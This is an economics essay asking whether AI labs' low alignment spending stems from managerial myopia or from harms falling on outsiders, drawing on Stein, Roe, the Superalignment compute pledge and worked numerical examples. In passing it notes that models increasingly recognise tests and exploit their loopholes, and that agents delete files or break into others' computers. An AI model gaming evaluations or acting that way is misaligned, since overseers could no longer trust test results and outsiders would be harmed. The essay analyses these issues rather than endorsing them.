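# Myopia or Externality as the Cause of Underinvestment in AI Alignment

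## What labs spend on alignment and what counts as too little

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Alignment spending is the money, staff and computing power that go into this work and into preventing harm from systems that behave otherwise. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do much of this spending. The research group Epoch AI counts OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI among the top frontier labs.

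Many people, including some former employees of these labs, think the labs spend too little on alignment. Economics offers two accounts of why a firm might do this. Managers may cut spending because their investors can't see what they cut. Or the firm may spend too little because most of the harm would fall on people outside it, who have no say in its budget. Choosing between these accounts requires some idea of what counts as alignment spending, how much labs spend, and how much they should.

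### What the spending buys

The most familiar part of alignment spending is research into training methods that give a model the intended goals and into ways to inspect its inner workings. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

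Besides research, labs spend on testing and monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sealed-off computing environments for models still in research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use them, and protection against misuse and misalignment once customers do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI said its new monitoring requires about a fifth more computing power.

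A lab can also pursue safety by delaying its models. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that OpenAI slowed the development and release of new models in August 2026 over security and alignment concerns. A delay involves no direct payment, but the lab forgoes the revenue that the finished model would have earned and loses ground to rivals. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the AI race may be incompatible with safety.

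Even the alignment costs that companies pay in money are hard to find in their accounts. Engineers who train a coding agent not to delete files its user wanted to keep have done alignment work, but they have also fixed a product that few people would otherwise pay for. Their salaries go under research and development, along with those of colleagues who make the agent faster. Spending on computing power is also hard to classify. Epoch AI found that final training runs take only a small share of the computing budget for research and development at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Frontier companies spend heavily on experiments, and a bill for chips does not show whether an experiment tested a safeguard or a new capability. An economist would call most alignment spending a hidden investment, meaning one that outsiders cannot tell apart from ordinary costs.

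Better bookkeeping could reveal some of what labs spend on alignment. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every computing job and its purpose, so that auditors can separate capabilities research from everything else. They needed a separate supplement to define the boundary between the two. They think companies under pressure would find ways around the basic version of the scheme, but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

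Outsiders have far less access than that. In autumn 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, got an unusually close look at Anthropic for a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the most informative evidence because Anthropic used its right to redact it. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but investors reading the published version still can't see that evidence.

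### What the labs are known to spend

No frontier lab is known to publish an audited dollar figure for alignment. The best available number is a one-week share of computing power from Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research led by AI systems took about 12%.

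The 6% figure is weak. It covers a single week, which may not be typical, and Anthropic itself decided which jobs counted as safety work. It leaves out the computing power that serves customers, including any safeguards that run there, and doesn't measure salaries or delays. The auditing error Dean and Larsen hope for could be as large as the whole figure if it means six percentage points.

Computing power is still a better measure of what labs put into alignment than dollars. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Computing power is probably also scarcer than cash at a company like Anthropic, so a safety team there competes with other teams more for chips than for money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the company's share-offering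 papers that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, but had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power and would need more.

There is less evidence for the other labs. OpenAI's 20% for monitoring can't be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's 6%, because the 20% is the extra load from one kind of safeguard and the 6% is a share of a research budget. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts the safety papers among each lab's publications, and describes the count as accurate but its connection to real effort as dubious. That seems right, since a lab can publish its safety work and keep its product research secret, or do the reverse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these are plans for managing risk, which can cost little to produce.

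### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise about alignment spending. It set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher.

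Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to the promised amount. Its allocation in the company's quarterly budget was far smaller, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. In May 2024, less than a year after the promise, Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people in all.

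The case for OpenAI depends largely on the pledge's wording. Nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. In a 2024 letter OpenAI described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety, without tying it to Superalignment, so work by other teams could count towards it. The words "to date" also fixed the amount at a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which becomes a smaller share of the total every time the company buys more chips. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares. They also disagreed about when the team ran short. Most said the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while one said the team had faced it from the start.

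Investors and other outsiders could see the promise but not whether it was being kept, and they learned of the shortfall only through leaks.

### Too little compared with what

Even a perfect figure for a lab's alignment spending would not show that it is too low without a benchmark, and people often borrow one from another industry. For example, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) notes that safety often accounts for 20–30% of the capital cost of a nuclear plant, and asks AI companies to commit a similar share of their computing power once models reach a set level of capability. That share may be a sensible starting point for negotiation, but spending on reactor safety does not show how much an alignment team would achieve with more computing power.

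Economists hold that spending should rise as long as each extra dollar brings in more than a dollar of benefit. The right amount therefore depends on whose benefit counts. The investors' optimum is the amount that fully informed investors would choose for their own financial return. The social optimum is the amount that someone would choose after counting everyone's gains and losses, including those of people who own no shares and use no AI. The economist Charles Jones has tried to estimate the social optimum for AI risk. The investors' share, which is the part of the total benefit that reaches the lab's own investors, links the two optima.

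An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a lab can spend on alignment in steps of $1 billion, each step prevents less harm than the one before, and investors receive a quarter of the benefit.

| Step of $1 billion | Benefit to everyone | Part that reaches investors |
|---|---|---|
| First | $12 billion | $3 billion |
| Second | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Third | $5 billion | $1.25 billion |
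| Fourth | $3 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Fifth | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Sixth | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion |

Informed investors would pay for the first three steps but not the fourth, which costs them $1 billion and returns $750 million. When the benefits to everyone are counted, the fourth and fifth steps are also worth their cost, but the sixth is not. A lab that spends $3 billion therefore spends as much as its informed investors want, but $2 billion less than the social optimum. Spending $1 billion is too little by both standards.

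A lab could also do less of some alignment work than its investors would like without doing too little for society. This could happen if the work mainly wins customers from a rival, because the lab's investors then gain what the rival's investors lose, and society as a whole gains little.

### Two explanations for a shortfall

The first explanation is myopia, in which a firm gives up investments that are worth more to its own investors than they cost, in order to look better now. The lab in the example that stops at $1 billion does this. Its managers know that the second and third steps would pay off, but only years later. Investors can see this quarter's profit and the date of the next model, but not the alignment spending, so a manager can make the lab look better by cutting it. The economist Jeremy Stein showed in 1989 that this behavior can persist even when investors expect it. On this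 account, investors are among those harmed and would welcome anyone stopping it.

The second explanation is an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than those making the decision. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients suffer and the lab's shareholders may barely notice. Here the lab stops at $3 billion. Even if its managers were patient and candid and its investors had read every internal document, they would decline the fourth step because most of its benefit would go to other people.

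A lab can underinvest because of both myopia and externalities, and then the shortfall has two parts. In the example, curing myopia raises the lab's spending from $1 billion to only $3 billion. That takes a horizon reform, such as pay that vests over many years, which makes managers or shareholders give more weight to the firm's own long-run value. Raising spending from $3 billion to $5 billion takes an internalizing reform, such as liability or a tax, which makes the firm pay for harm to outsiders. A government that mistakes one cause for the other could pass a law that works as designed but leaves most of the shortfall in place.

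Investors differ from lab to lab. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to companies that have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI is still private, with a listing expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Owning shares does not always bring control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial stake generally elects most of the board, and a company formed by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.

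### Whether there is a shortfall at all

Some people reject the premise that labs spend too little. If the risk is small, every entry in the table shrinks and a lab may already spend enough. In support, they can cite the damage so far. ptd, who wants much more safety spending, estimates that arguably the worst AI attack to date caused $3–6 billion in damage, compared with $700 billion for the Chernobyl disaster. But past losses are a poor guide to a technology that changes this fast. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about the risks arrives slowly. They add that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it. Clean test results would therefore support the sceptics only if the testers could show that the models had not noticed the test. Serious incidents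 outside the laboratory, or near misses, would count against the sceptics' view.

Others accept that the risk is real but doubt that more money would reduce it, usually because too few people can do the work. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page whose figures are closer to rough guesses than measurements, estimates that 70–85% of the money would be used productively if the field spent $1–2 billion a year, and 50–70% at $2–5 billion. By those guesses, more spending would still achieve something. The shortage of people may also ease as AI systems take over more of the research, since a lab could then do more safety work by using more chips instead of hiring. This may not work well, because someone still has to check the results.

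Models cannot settle this yet. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, simulated a lab that shifts computing power from customers to safety research early on. The shift cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the baseline, and from 25% to 14% when the starting risk was lower. These large effects depend on how quickly safety research is assumed to produce useful knowledge, which the doubters dispute.

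More direct evidence would come from inside the labs. The doubters would have a strong case if safety teams left computing power unused, or if a team's results barely improved after its budget doubled. The little that has leaked out suggests the opposite. One of Kahn's sources said a lack of computing power had held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas, though this is one person's account of one team, from a time when models were far weaker.

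## How managers come to cut hidden spending that their investors would value

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, explains why managers may act myopically, cutting worthwhile projects to raise reported profit, even when investors understand exactly what they are doing.

Froot, Perold and Stein, in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, illustrate the problem with two companies. Each is considering adding $100 million to its research budget and expects $300 million of extra profit in return. Company A's shareholders understand the project as well as its managers do, so the company's market value rises by $200 million as soon as they hear of it. Shareholders who intend to sell next week gain as much as those who will stay for ten years. Company B's shareholders see only that earnings have fallen by $100 million. They can't tell whether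 the money went into a good project or the business is failing, so they sensibly pay less for the shares.

Company B's managers have a reason to drop the project only if they care about today's share price, the price reacts to current profit, and shareholders can't tell the investment from an ordinary cost. Stein models all three conditions and calculates how much good investment the managers will give up.

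### Earnings, hidden borrowing and the share price

In the model, a firm's reported earnings in year t are

eₜ = zₜ + vₜ + bₜ − c(bₜ₋₁)

The first two terms are the firm's natural earnings, which it would report if its managers didn't inflate them. The permanent part, z, changes each year by a random amount that never fades, as when a lab wins customers who stay. The temporary part, v, lasts one year, like a single large order. Neither managers nor investors can observe the two parts separately.

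Managers can raise this year's earnings by an amount b, which Stein calls "borrowing", by skipping projects or selling assets too early. Next year the firm loses c(b), the earnings those projects and assets would have brought in. The slope c'(b) is the amount of next year's earnings lost for the last dollar borrowed. It starts at 1 + r, where r is the yearly return that shareholders require, and it rises with b because managers give up their least profitable projects first. The firm is therefore worth most to its shareholders when b is zero.

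Stein calls it a crucial assumption that outsiders cannot see b. The assumption doesn't hold for a new factory, because anyone can identify the spending. Stein's examples of hidden investment are extra staff to look after clients and low prices that win market share, both of which look like weak profits while the investment is under way. Accountants list research and development separately, but Stein points out that no accounting rule can perfectly separate investment from running costs. Alignment work inside a research budget is even harder to pick out.

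Investors use reported earnings to estimate what the firm will earn in future. They first correct the figure for the borrowing they expect, then average the corrected earnings of this year and earlier years, with a weight of α₀ on the current year. That weight depends on how much of the movement in earnings tends to last. If k is the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the temporary ones, then

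α₀ = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2

When the permanent shocks have half the variance of the temporary ones, α₀ is 0.5. When they have about an eighth of the variance, α₀ is 0.3, because investors have learned that a good year is often temporary.

An extra dollar of current earnings therefore raises the forecast for every future year by α₀ dollars. A dollar a year forever is worth 1/r dollars today, so the share price rises by α₀/r. If r is 10% and α₀ is 0.5, one more dollar of reported earnings adds five dollars to the firm's market value.

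### What a manager gains from a cut

The manager in the model owns shares and collects this year's earnings as a dividend. The manager then sells a fraction π of the shares at the market price P and keeps the rest. Stein offers other readings of π as well. It could be the chance of a takeover that forces the manager to sell, or a measure of how badly the firm needs to issue new shares. It could also reflect pay that depends on the share price, or the wishes of shareholders who need cash soon. Whatever the reason, the manager tries to maximize

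eₜ + πPₜ + (1 − π)eₜ₊₁/(1 + r)

Now suppose the manager borrows one more dollar. This year's earnings rise by a dollar. The share price rises by α₀/r, and the manager captures the fraction π of that. Next year's earnings fall by c'(b), but the manager bears only the fraction 1 − π of the loss, discounted by a year. The manager keeps borrowing until the gain equals the loss:

1 + πα₀/r = (1 − π)c'(b)/(1 + r)

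Rearranging this gives Stein's equilibrium condition:

c'(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/r]

The right-hand side, minus one, is the return that a hidden project must offer to survive. If managers ignore today's share price, π is zero and the required return is r, which is what shareholders want. With r at 10%, the condition gives these results:

| Weight on today's share price, π | Weight on current earnings, α₀ | c'(b) | Return a project needs to survive |
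|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1.10 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.38 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 175% |

A small concern with the share price is enough to triple the required return. In the third row, investors ignore current earnings altogether, but the manager still collects all of this year's gain and then sells a fifth of the shares to buyers who cannot see the cut. Those buyers therefore bear a fifth of the cost.

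Because these inputs are invented and the model is simplified, the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than a figure like 175%. One simplification is that the manager acts as though the unsold shares will never be sold, then sells some of them the next year. Stein admits this is slightly inconsistent but says the main results don't depend on it.

The same numbers can explain underinvestment by the lab in the earlier example, which could spend on alignment in steps of $1 billion. The first three steps were worth $3 billion, $2 billion and $1.25 billion to its investors. Suppose the lab faces this choice every year and the benefits, valued in today's money, arrive a year after the spending. For simplicity, suppose also that its manager owns all the shares at the start. With π at 0.2 and α₀ at 0.5, cutting any one step brings the manager $1 billion in earnings now and a fifth of a $5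 billion rise in the share price, for a total of $2 billion. The cut costs the manager four-fifths of the step's benefit, which is $2.4 billion for the first step, $1.6 billion for the second and $1 billion for the third. The manager therefore keeps the first step and cuts the other two, although investors would have wanted all three. With the milder values in the table's second row, the manager keeps all three.

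### Why investors are not fooled and managers are still trapped

Investors in this lab know the manager's incentives and can work out that $2 billion of worthwhile spending is missing. They also know that last year's cuts are reducing this year's earnings. Each year the lab saves $2 billion but loses about $3.6 billion that the previous year's skipped work would have earned, so its earnings are about $1.6 billion lower than they need to be. At a 10% return, its shares are worth about $16 billion less than those of an identical lab that never cuts, and investors knowingly pay that lower price.

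The cuts continue even though the manager owns shares too, because restoring the spending would lower the share price. Suppose the manager funds all three steps this year. Investors can't see the extra work, so they still assume that the lab has spent $1 billion on alignment and read the $2 billion drop in earnings as a sign of weaker business. With α₀ at 0.5, they lower their forecast by $1 billion for every future year, and the lab loses $10 billion of market value.

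If investors instead trusted the lab to fund everything, the manager could cut $2 billion of spending, and investors would mistake the savings for better business and bid the lab's value up by $10 billion. Whatever investors believe, the manager does better by cutting, and investors know this, so they expect cuts. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept silent. The manager could avoid this outcome by promising not to cut, but only if investors could check the promise. OpenAI's outside investors could not easily check its 20% pledge.

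Economists call this behavior signal-jamming. The manager distorts a figure that investors use to judge the firm, even though the investors expect the distortion and allow for it. *Promotion Signaling and Signal Jamming* (2026) traces the idea to two earlier models. In Bengt Holmström's 1982 model, employees choose how hard to work when others can see only their output. In Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1986 model, an established firm secretly influences a newcomer's profits. The 2026 paper adds the possibility that the people reading the signal can pay to recover the lost information. A lab's investors might similarly pay for an audit, if an auditor could get good enough access.

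### The premise that investors want the spending

Stein's result assumes that the sacrificed project returns more than r to the firm's own shareholders. This assumption enters the model through c(b), which counts only earnings that the firm itself loses. Stein sets c'(0) equal to 1 + r, so a firm with no hidden borrowing already has every project that meets its shareholders' required return, and no others. Any cut therefore removes a project that shareholders would have paid for.

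Many projects also benefit people outside the firm. Suppose a dollar spent on a project produces G dollars of benefit next year, of which the firm receives a share s. Cutting the project costs the firm only sG. Fully informed shareholders would want the cut if sG is less than 1 + r, but the manager makes it if sG is less than the higher threshold in Stein's condition. Myopia therefore explains the loss only of projects for which sG lies between these two thresholds.

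The fourth step of alignment spending in the example lies below both, since investors would get back only $750 million of the $1 billion it costs. Stein's result does not apply to this step because shareholders never wanted the project, so neither the manager's concern with the share price nor the secrecy of the spending matters.

Myopia can still hurt outsiders when it leads a manager to cut a project that investors want. When the manager cuts the second step, investors save $1 billion but lose $2 billion of benefit, and everyone else loses $6 billion.

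Some alignment work appears to meet Stein's premise. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for instance, models an AI provider that can charge business customers more for access to a safer system. Other work protects people who pay the lab nothing. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) covers AI agents that harm other firms, in which case private investors may leave part of the harm out of their decisions.

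Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, compared American public companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts with companies that just missed them. Research and development spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at the companies that just met their forecasts, and their patents also grew much less over the following years. Spending on buildings and equipment did not clearly differ, which makes sense because accounting rules spread its cost over many years. Total pay for chief executives and finance chiefs was 3.6% higher at the companies that just met their forecasts. Terry cautions that these comparisons do not establish cause. They also don't show whether shareholders wanted the research, but they look a good deal like managers cutting it to protect themselves.

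Stein's model and Terry's both fit these facts. In Terry's model, managers enjoy running large research programs and would spend more on them than shareholders want, so boards penalize managers who miss profit targets. Terry estimates that this pressure raises the value of firms by about 1%. It is also estimated to lower economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and social welfare by about 1%, because much of the benefit of research goes to other firms and to customers. In Stein's model, by contrast, shareholders lose from the pressure.

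In Stein's model, managers left alone would invest exactly the amount that serves shareholders, while in Terry's they would invest too much. A lab run by people who care about alignment for its own sake could resemble Terry's firms, in which case its investors might welcome some pressure on the safety budget.

### Other things that people call myopia

People also use "myopia" and "short-termism" for problems that Stein's model does not describe, such as a high discount rate. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* looks for evidence that investors discount distant cash flows more heavily than they used to. If a lab's investors require a return of 33% a year, a manager who ignores today's share price will reject the same projects as the manager in the table's second row. The budgets would be identical, but here the investors want those projects rejected, and more information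 about the projects would not change their minds.

Executives may also leave before the consequences of their decisions appear. If investors can see a harmful cut, the share price falls at once, and an executive who owns many shares loses money before leaving. Short tenures therefore do the most damage when the spending is hidden, or when pay depends on this year's profit and the executive owns few shares. The second case can occur even if investors know everything the executive knows, and changing the pay contract may be enough to fix it.

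A whole society can also neglect its future. Voters and their governments may give little weight to people who will be alive in 2100, and so pass laws that require little of AI companies. This neglect would remain even if managers and investors were perfectly candid with each other.

The legal scholar Mark Roe distinguishes short-termism from externalities. The two are easy to confuse because many harms to outsiders appear late, but an externality can also be immediate, as when an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer.

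### Jensen's objection

Many economists doubted that a well-functioning stock market could cause myopia. Jensen, a finance professor at Harvard, argued in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers* that if share prices reflect all the profits a firm can expect, a manager who sacrifices the future will see the price fall. He did believe that some managers were myopic, sometimes because they owned little stock and had pay contracts that rewarded accounting profit, and sometimes because they misunderstood what moves share prices. On this view, managers should care more about the share price, and takeovers are a useful threat to those who don't.

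Jensen had evidence that investors look ahead. They paid high prices for shares in young companies with little record of profit, such as the biotechnology firm Genentech. Share prices rose when companies announced more investment, except in the oil industry. Economists at the US Securities and Exchange Commission studied 324 firms and found a similar rise after announcements of more research spending. They also found that firms with high research spending were no more vulnerable to takeover than other firms.

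Stein accepts that markets can be efficient but rejects what Jensen infers about managers. In Stein's model, prices are right on average, and managers who care more about them cut more hidden spending. A price rise after a new project is announced doesn't show that managers invest enough, because worse underinvestment should make the rise larger. If managers fund only projects that return at least 175%, investors who hear of a new one know it must be excellent, so the share price should rise by more than it would at a firm that accepts anything above 10%.

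Stein's argument concerns investment that investors can't see, whereas announced investments are visible. Bebchuk and Stole (1994) show in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment...* that managers who care about the short-term share price invest too little when investors can't see how much the firm invests, and too much when investors can see the amount but not how productive it is. By that logic, a lab could build more data centers than its shareholders would want while underfunding alignment work that outsiders can't see.

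Jensen's side can still object that Stein's theory is hard to refute. Stein acknowledges that ordinary accounting data cannot refute many kinds of myopia, since managers are most likely to sacrifice what the accounts don't show. The damage is hard to measure for the same reason. In the June 2026 revision of *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2022) note that there is still little large-scale evidence of big losses in long-term firm value. Stein's model shows that myopia can occur even when investors are rational, but it does not establish how much of it a particular firm suffers.

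Some market pressure may also be useful, because managers with no outside check can waste money on projects that serve only themselves. Stein replies that investors who can't see everything will remove some good projects along with the bad ones. Pressure that stops a pointless acquisition may also stop a good piece of safety research.

### Why young firms may feel less pressure

Jensen's example of Genentech points to a real limit on the theory, which Stein explains with α₀, the weight investors give to current earnings. A young company's value may depend on a product that does not exist yet, so its current earnings are a poor guide to its future. Investors therefore give them little weight, and managers gain little by inflating them. Stein quotes a joke among analysts of high-technology start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." The pressure to inflate earnings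 should therefore grow as a firm matures and its profits become a better guide to its future.

There is some evidence that this sensitivity matters. *Does the Stock Market Harm Investment Incentives?* compares listed American firms with similar unlisted ones. The listed firms invest less, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to current profits, as Stein's formula predicts. The study concludes that the stock market harms investment at least for the fast-growing companies in its sample, so rapid growth does not seem to protect firms completely.

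Managers can distort growth as well as earnings. In *Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein 2008), managers choose between raising sales and raising the profit on each sale, and those who care about the current share price favor whichever number investors are watching. Managers of an unprofitable lab might feel little pressure over earnings but a great deal over revenue growth or the date of the next model. They could then move engineers from hidden alignment work to the launch, for the same reason that a mature company's managers cut costs before the end of a quarter.

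A rich parent company can fund a young business so that it doesn't need to issue shares, which lowers π. But investors judge the parent partly by its current earnings, and the parent may take money from the young business to raise them. Stein therefore argues that a biotechnology firm and a mature company may do better as separate companies, even if the mature company has cash to spare. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are both part of mature, profitable companies.

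Stein describes the case of Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance small technology firms. These firms' losses did not normally appear in Analog's income statement until an accounting change in 1985 forced the company to report them. Analog's yearly investment in the firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986 and was $6.1 million in 1987, while its own research budget kept growing briskly. Stein treats the case as suggestive. It does not fit the argument perfectly, because Analog reported the new expense on a separate line, which should have helped investors recognize it as investment.

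### When a cut is a sign of strength

In Stein's model, investors learn nothing from a cut because they expect every manager to make the same one. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu argue that a cut can sometimes be informative. Suppose a firm's share price has just fallen, and its manager knows whether the trouble is temporary or lasting. Investors don't know, and they can't easily verify what the manager tells them. If the trouble is temporary, the manager can cut research to report better earnings. This is harder for a firm in lasting trouble, because its earnings without the cut are likely to be lower and the cut would do it more harm. Good earnings therefore lead investors to think better of the firm, although they still can't be certain that its trouble is temporary.

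Aghamolla and colleagues tested the idea with an American mutual fund scandal that began in 2003. Investors pulled money out of 25 groups of funds accused of illegal trading, which forced the funds to sell shares in companies uninvolved in the scandal. Companies in which those funds held larger stakes became much more likely to cut research while meeting or narrowly beating analysts' forecasts. Among the companies most exposed to the funds, those that did this had returns about 0.9% higher over the three days around the earnings announcement, after adjusting for the size of the earnings surprise.

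For at least two years, their shares also did better than those of similar companies that had missed their forecasts. Research spending was lower for two quarters at the companies that had made cuts, then the gap closed and eventually reversed. That pattern fits a temporary sacrifice better than a lasting decline. The share-price comparison is weaker evidence that the cuts created value, because it compares companies that were probably healthy with companies that were probably damaged. The healthy ones might have recovered anyway, though more slowly.

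Cutting research still does harm under this theory. In the model, every firm invests less than it would if it did not have to prove its soundness to investors, and managers who care more about the short-term share price cut more deeply. Companies with very strong earnings have less need to cut, and in the data, those that beat their forecasts by a wide margin did not do so by cutting research. Investors may thus infer that a company that has cut good research is sound and bid up its shares, even though they would have preferred it to keep the research as well.

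## Harm that falls on outsiders, and why patience does not remove it

An externality falls on people outside the decision, so a firm can harm them greatly while serving its investors well.

Whether a harm is an externality depends on who ends up bearing it. If customers know that a product is dangerous, they pay less for it, and the firm bears the cost through the lower price. The firm also bears the cost if a court makes it compensate everyone it hurts. In both cases, economists say that the firm internalizes the cost. Victims can sometimes bargain with the firm instead. *The Externality of Discounted Externalities* (Greenfield and Partnoy, 2025) repeats the classic example of a railroad whose sparks burn a farmer's crops. The farmer can pay the railroad to install devices that catch the sparks, if the devices cost less than the crops are worth. But people whose savings an AI agent might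 help steal next year don't yet know that they will be victims, so they can't bargain with the lab that is training it.

### A firm that never discounts the future

Suppose a lab could spend $10 million a year on a safeguard that stops criminals from using its model for fraud. Without the safeguard, the criminals steal $50 million a year from people who have never dealt with the lab. Each year of fraud costs the lab $4 million in lawsuits and lost customers, but not until 20 years later.

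A lab that discounts future costs at 10% a year treats that $4 million as about $600,000 today and skips the safeguard. A lab that doesn't discount at all counts the full $4 million but still skips the safeguard, which costs $10 million. Neither lab counts the other $46 million, because that harm falls on outsiders.

In general, let B be what the firm saves by allowing a harm, H the whole harm, s the share of it that comes back to the firm, and T the number of years before it does. With a discount rate of r, the firm allows the harm whenever

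B > sH/(1 + r)ᵀ

For a perfectly patient firm, r is zero and the right-hand side becomes sH. Patience therefore prevents a harm only if B lies between sH/(1 + r)ᵀ and sH. If B lies between sH and H, the harm is greater than the saving, but even a perfectly patient firm still causes it.

If the lab bore 30% of the loss instead of 8%, it would pay $15 million after 20 years. A patient lab would then buy the safeguard, but an impatient one would still skip it, because at a 10% discount rate that payment is only $2.2 million today.

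### Roe's two types of corporate failure

Mark Roe builds a broader argument on this distinction in *What is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022). He starts with a short-term stock market, which would give too much weight to immediate results and too little to later ones. Firms would then invest too little, cut research, and spend cash buying back their own shares. These failures, which Roe calls Type A, make the firm itself do worse in the long run.

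Roe's Type B covers damage to the environment, mistreatment of employees, and financial risks that endanger the whole economy. Roe argues that these happen because a firm can keep the profits and leave the costs to others, though critics often call them short-termism as well. A profit-seeking firm will leave these costs to others unless regulation makes it pay or its executives hold back out of conscience.

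The next premise is that firms face this temptation however far ahead they plan. Roe compares the firm with someone who drives to work. The driver may worry a lot about the climate in 2050, but one car makes almost no difference to it, and nearly all the harm from its exhaust falls on other people. Similarly, oil companies plan decades ahead but still sell oil.

A longer horizon leads a firm to consider costs it will have to pay later, but not costs it will never pay. Roe concludes that longer horizons can solve Type A problems but will do little for Type B problems, which call for a measure that makes the firm pay, such as a carbon tax.

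Bankers' pay before the 2008 financial crisis is a useful test of the argument, because many people blamed the crisis on bonuses tied to a single year's profit. Roe imagines bankers who must hold their bank's stock for the long run. They would still choose a strategy that earns them a million dollars in most years and occasionally costs the economy a trillion, because the bank and its executives bear only a tiny share of that loss. Studies disagree about whether deferring pay for longer made banks safer. Banks that gave executives more of their pay as fixed pensions did better in the crisis. Such pensions gain nothing when a gamble succeeds and lose value when it fails.

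Roe's argument is strongest for harms that stay almost entirely outside the firm. He claims that short-term pressure is unlikely to be the main cause of pollution or fraud, not that it has never made them worse. But his argument doesn't fully account for executives' consciences. Executives whom shareholders can't easily remove have more freedom to protect outsiders at the firm's expense, so a reform meant to lengthen time horizons might reduce Type B harm by accident. Whether it does depends on the executives, who could use that freedom for something else.

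### The dispute over the European Commission's study

In July 2020 the European Commission published a study of corporate governance by the accounting firm EY, which concluded that listed companies in the EU tend to favor shareholders' short-term benefits over their own long-term interests. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes study on directors’ duties and sustainable corporate governance*, Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, welcomed the study as a guide to "the root causes of 'short-termism'". He used "sustainable governance" to mean decisions that consider environmental, social and human impact over the long term.

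Roe, Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *The European Commission's Sustainable Corporate Governance Report*, object that the EY study conflates separate problems. EY counted the interests of employees, customers, the environment and society at large among the "interests of the company". By that definition, a company that profits from polluting for fifty years is neglecting its own long-term interests. The critics define short-termism more narrowly, as a focus on short-term gains at the expense of larger losses later, and distinguish it from externalities and from the question of who deserves a larger share of company earnings.

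Confusing myopia with externality can lead to bad policy. EY treated high payouts to shareholders as a sign of short-termism, and found that oil and gas companies had the second-highest payout rate of any industry. Roe and colleagues point out that, by that logic, governments should press these companies to keep the money and invest it, quite possibly in more drilling. EY also listed tax avoidance among the effects of short-termism. But companies spend heavily up front to lower their future taxes, so a more myopic company might well pay more tax. Ikea, for example, began negotiating one such tax arrangement seven years before completing it.

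The critics also argue that short-termism mainly hurts the companies that practice it, so their owners should want to stop it. Owners have no such motive when their industry harms outsiders, which makes the case for regulation much stronger.

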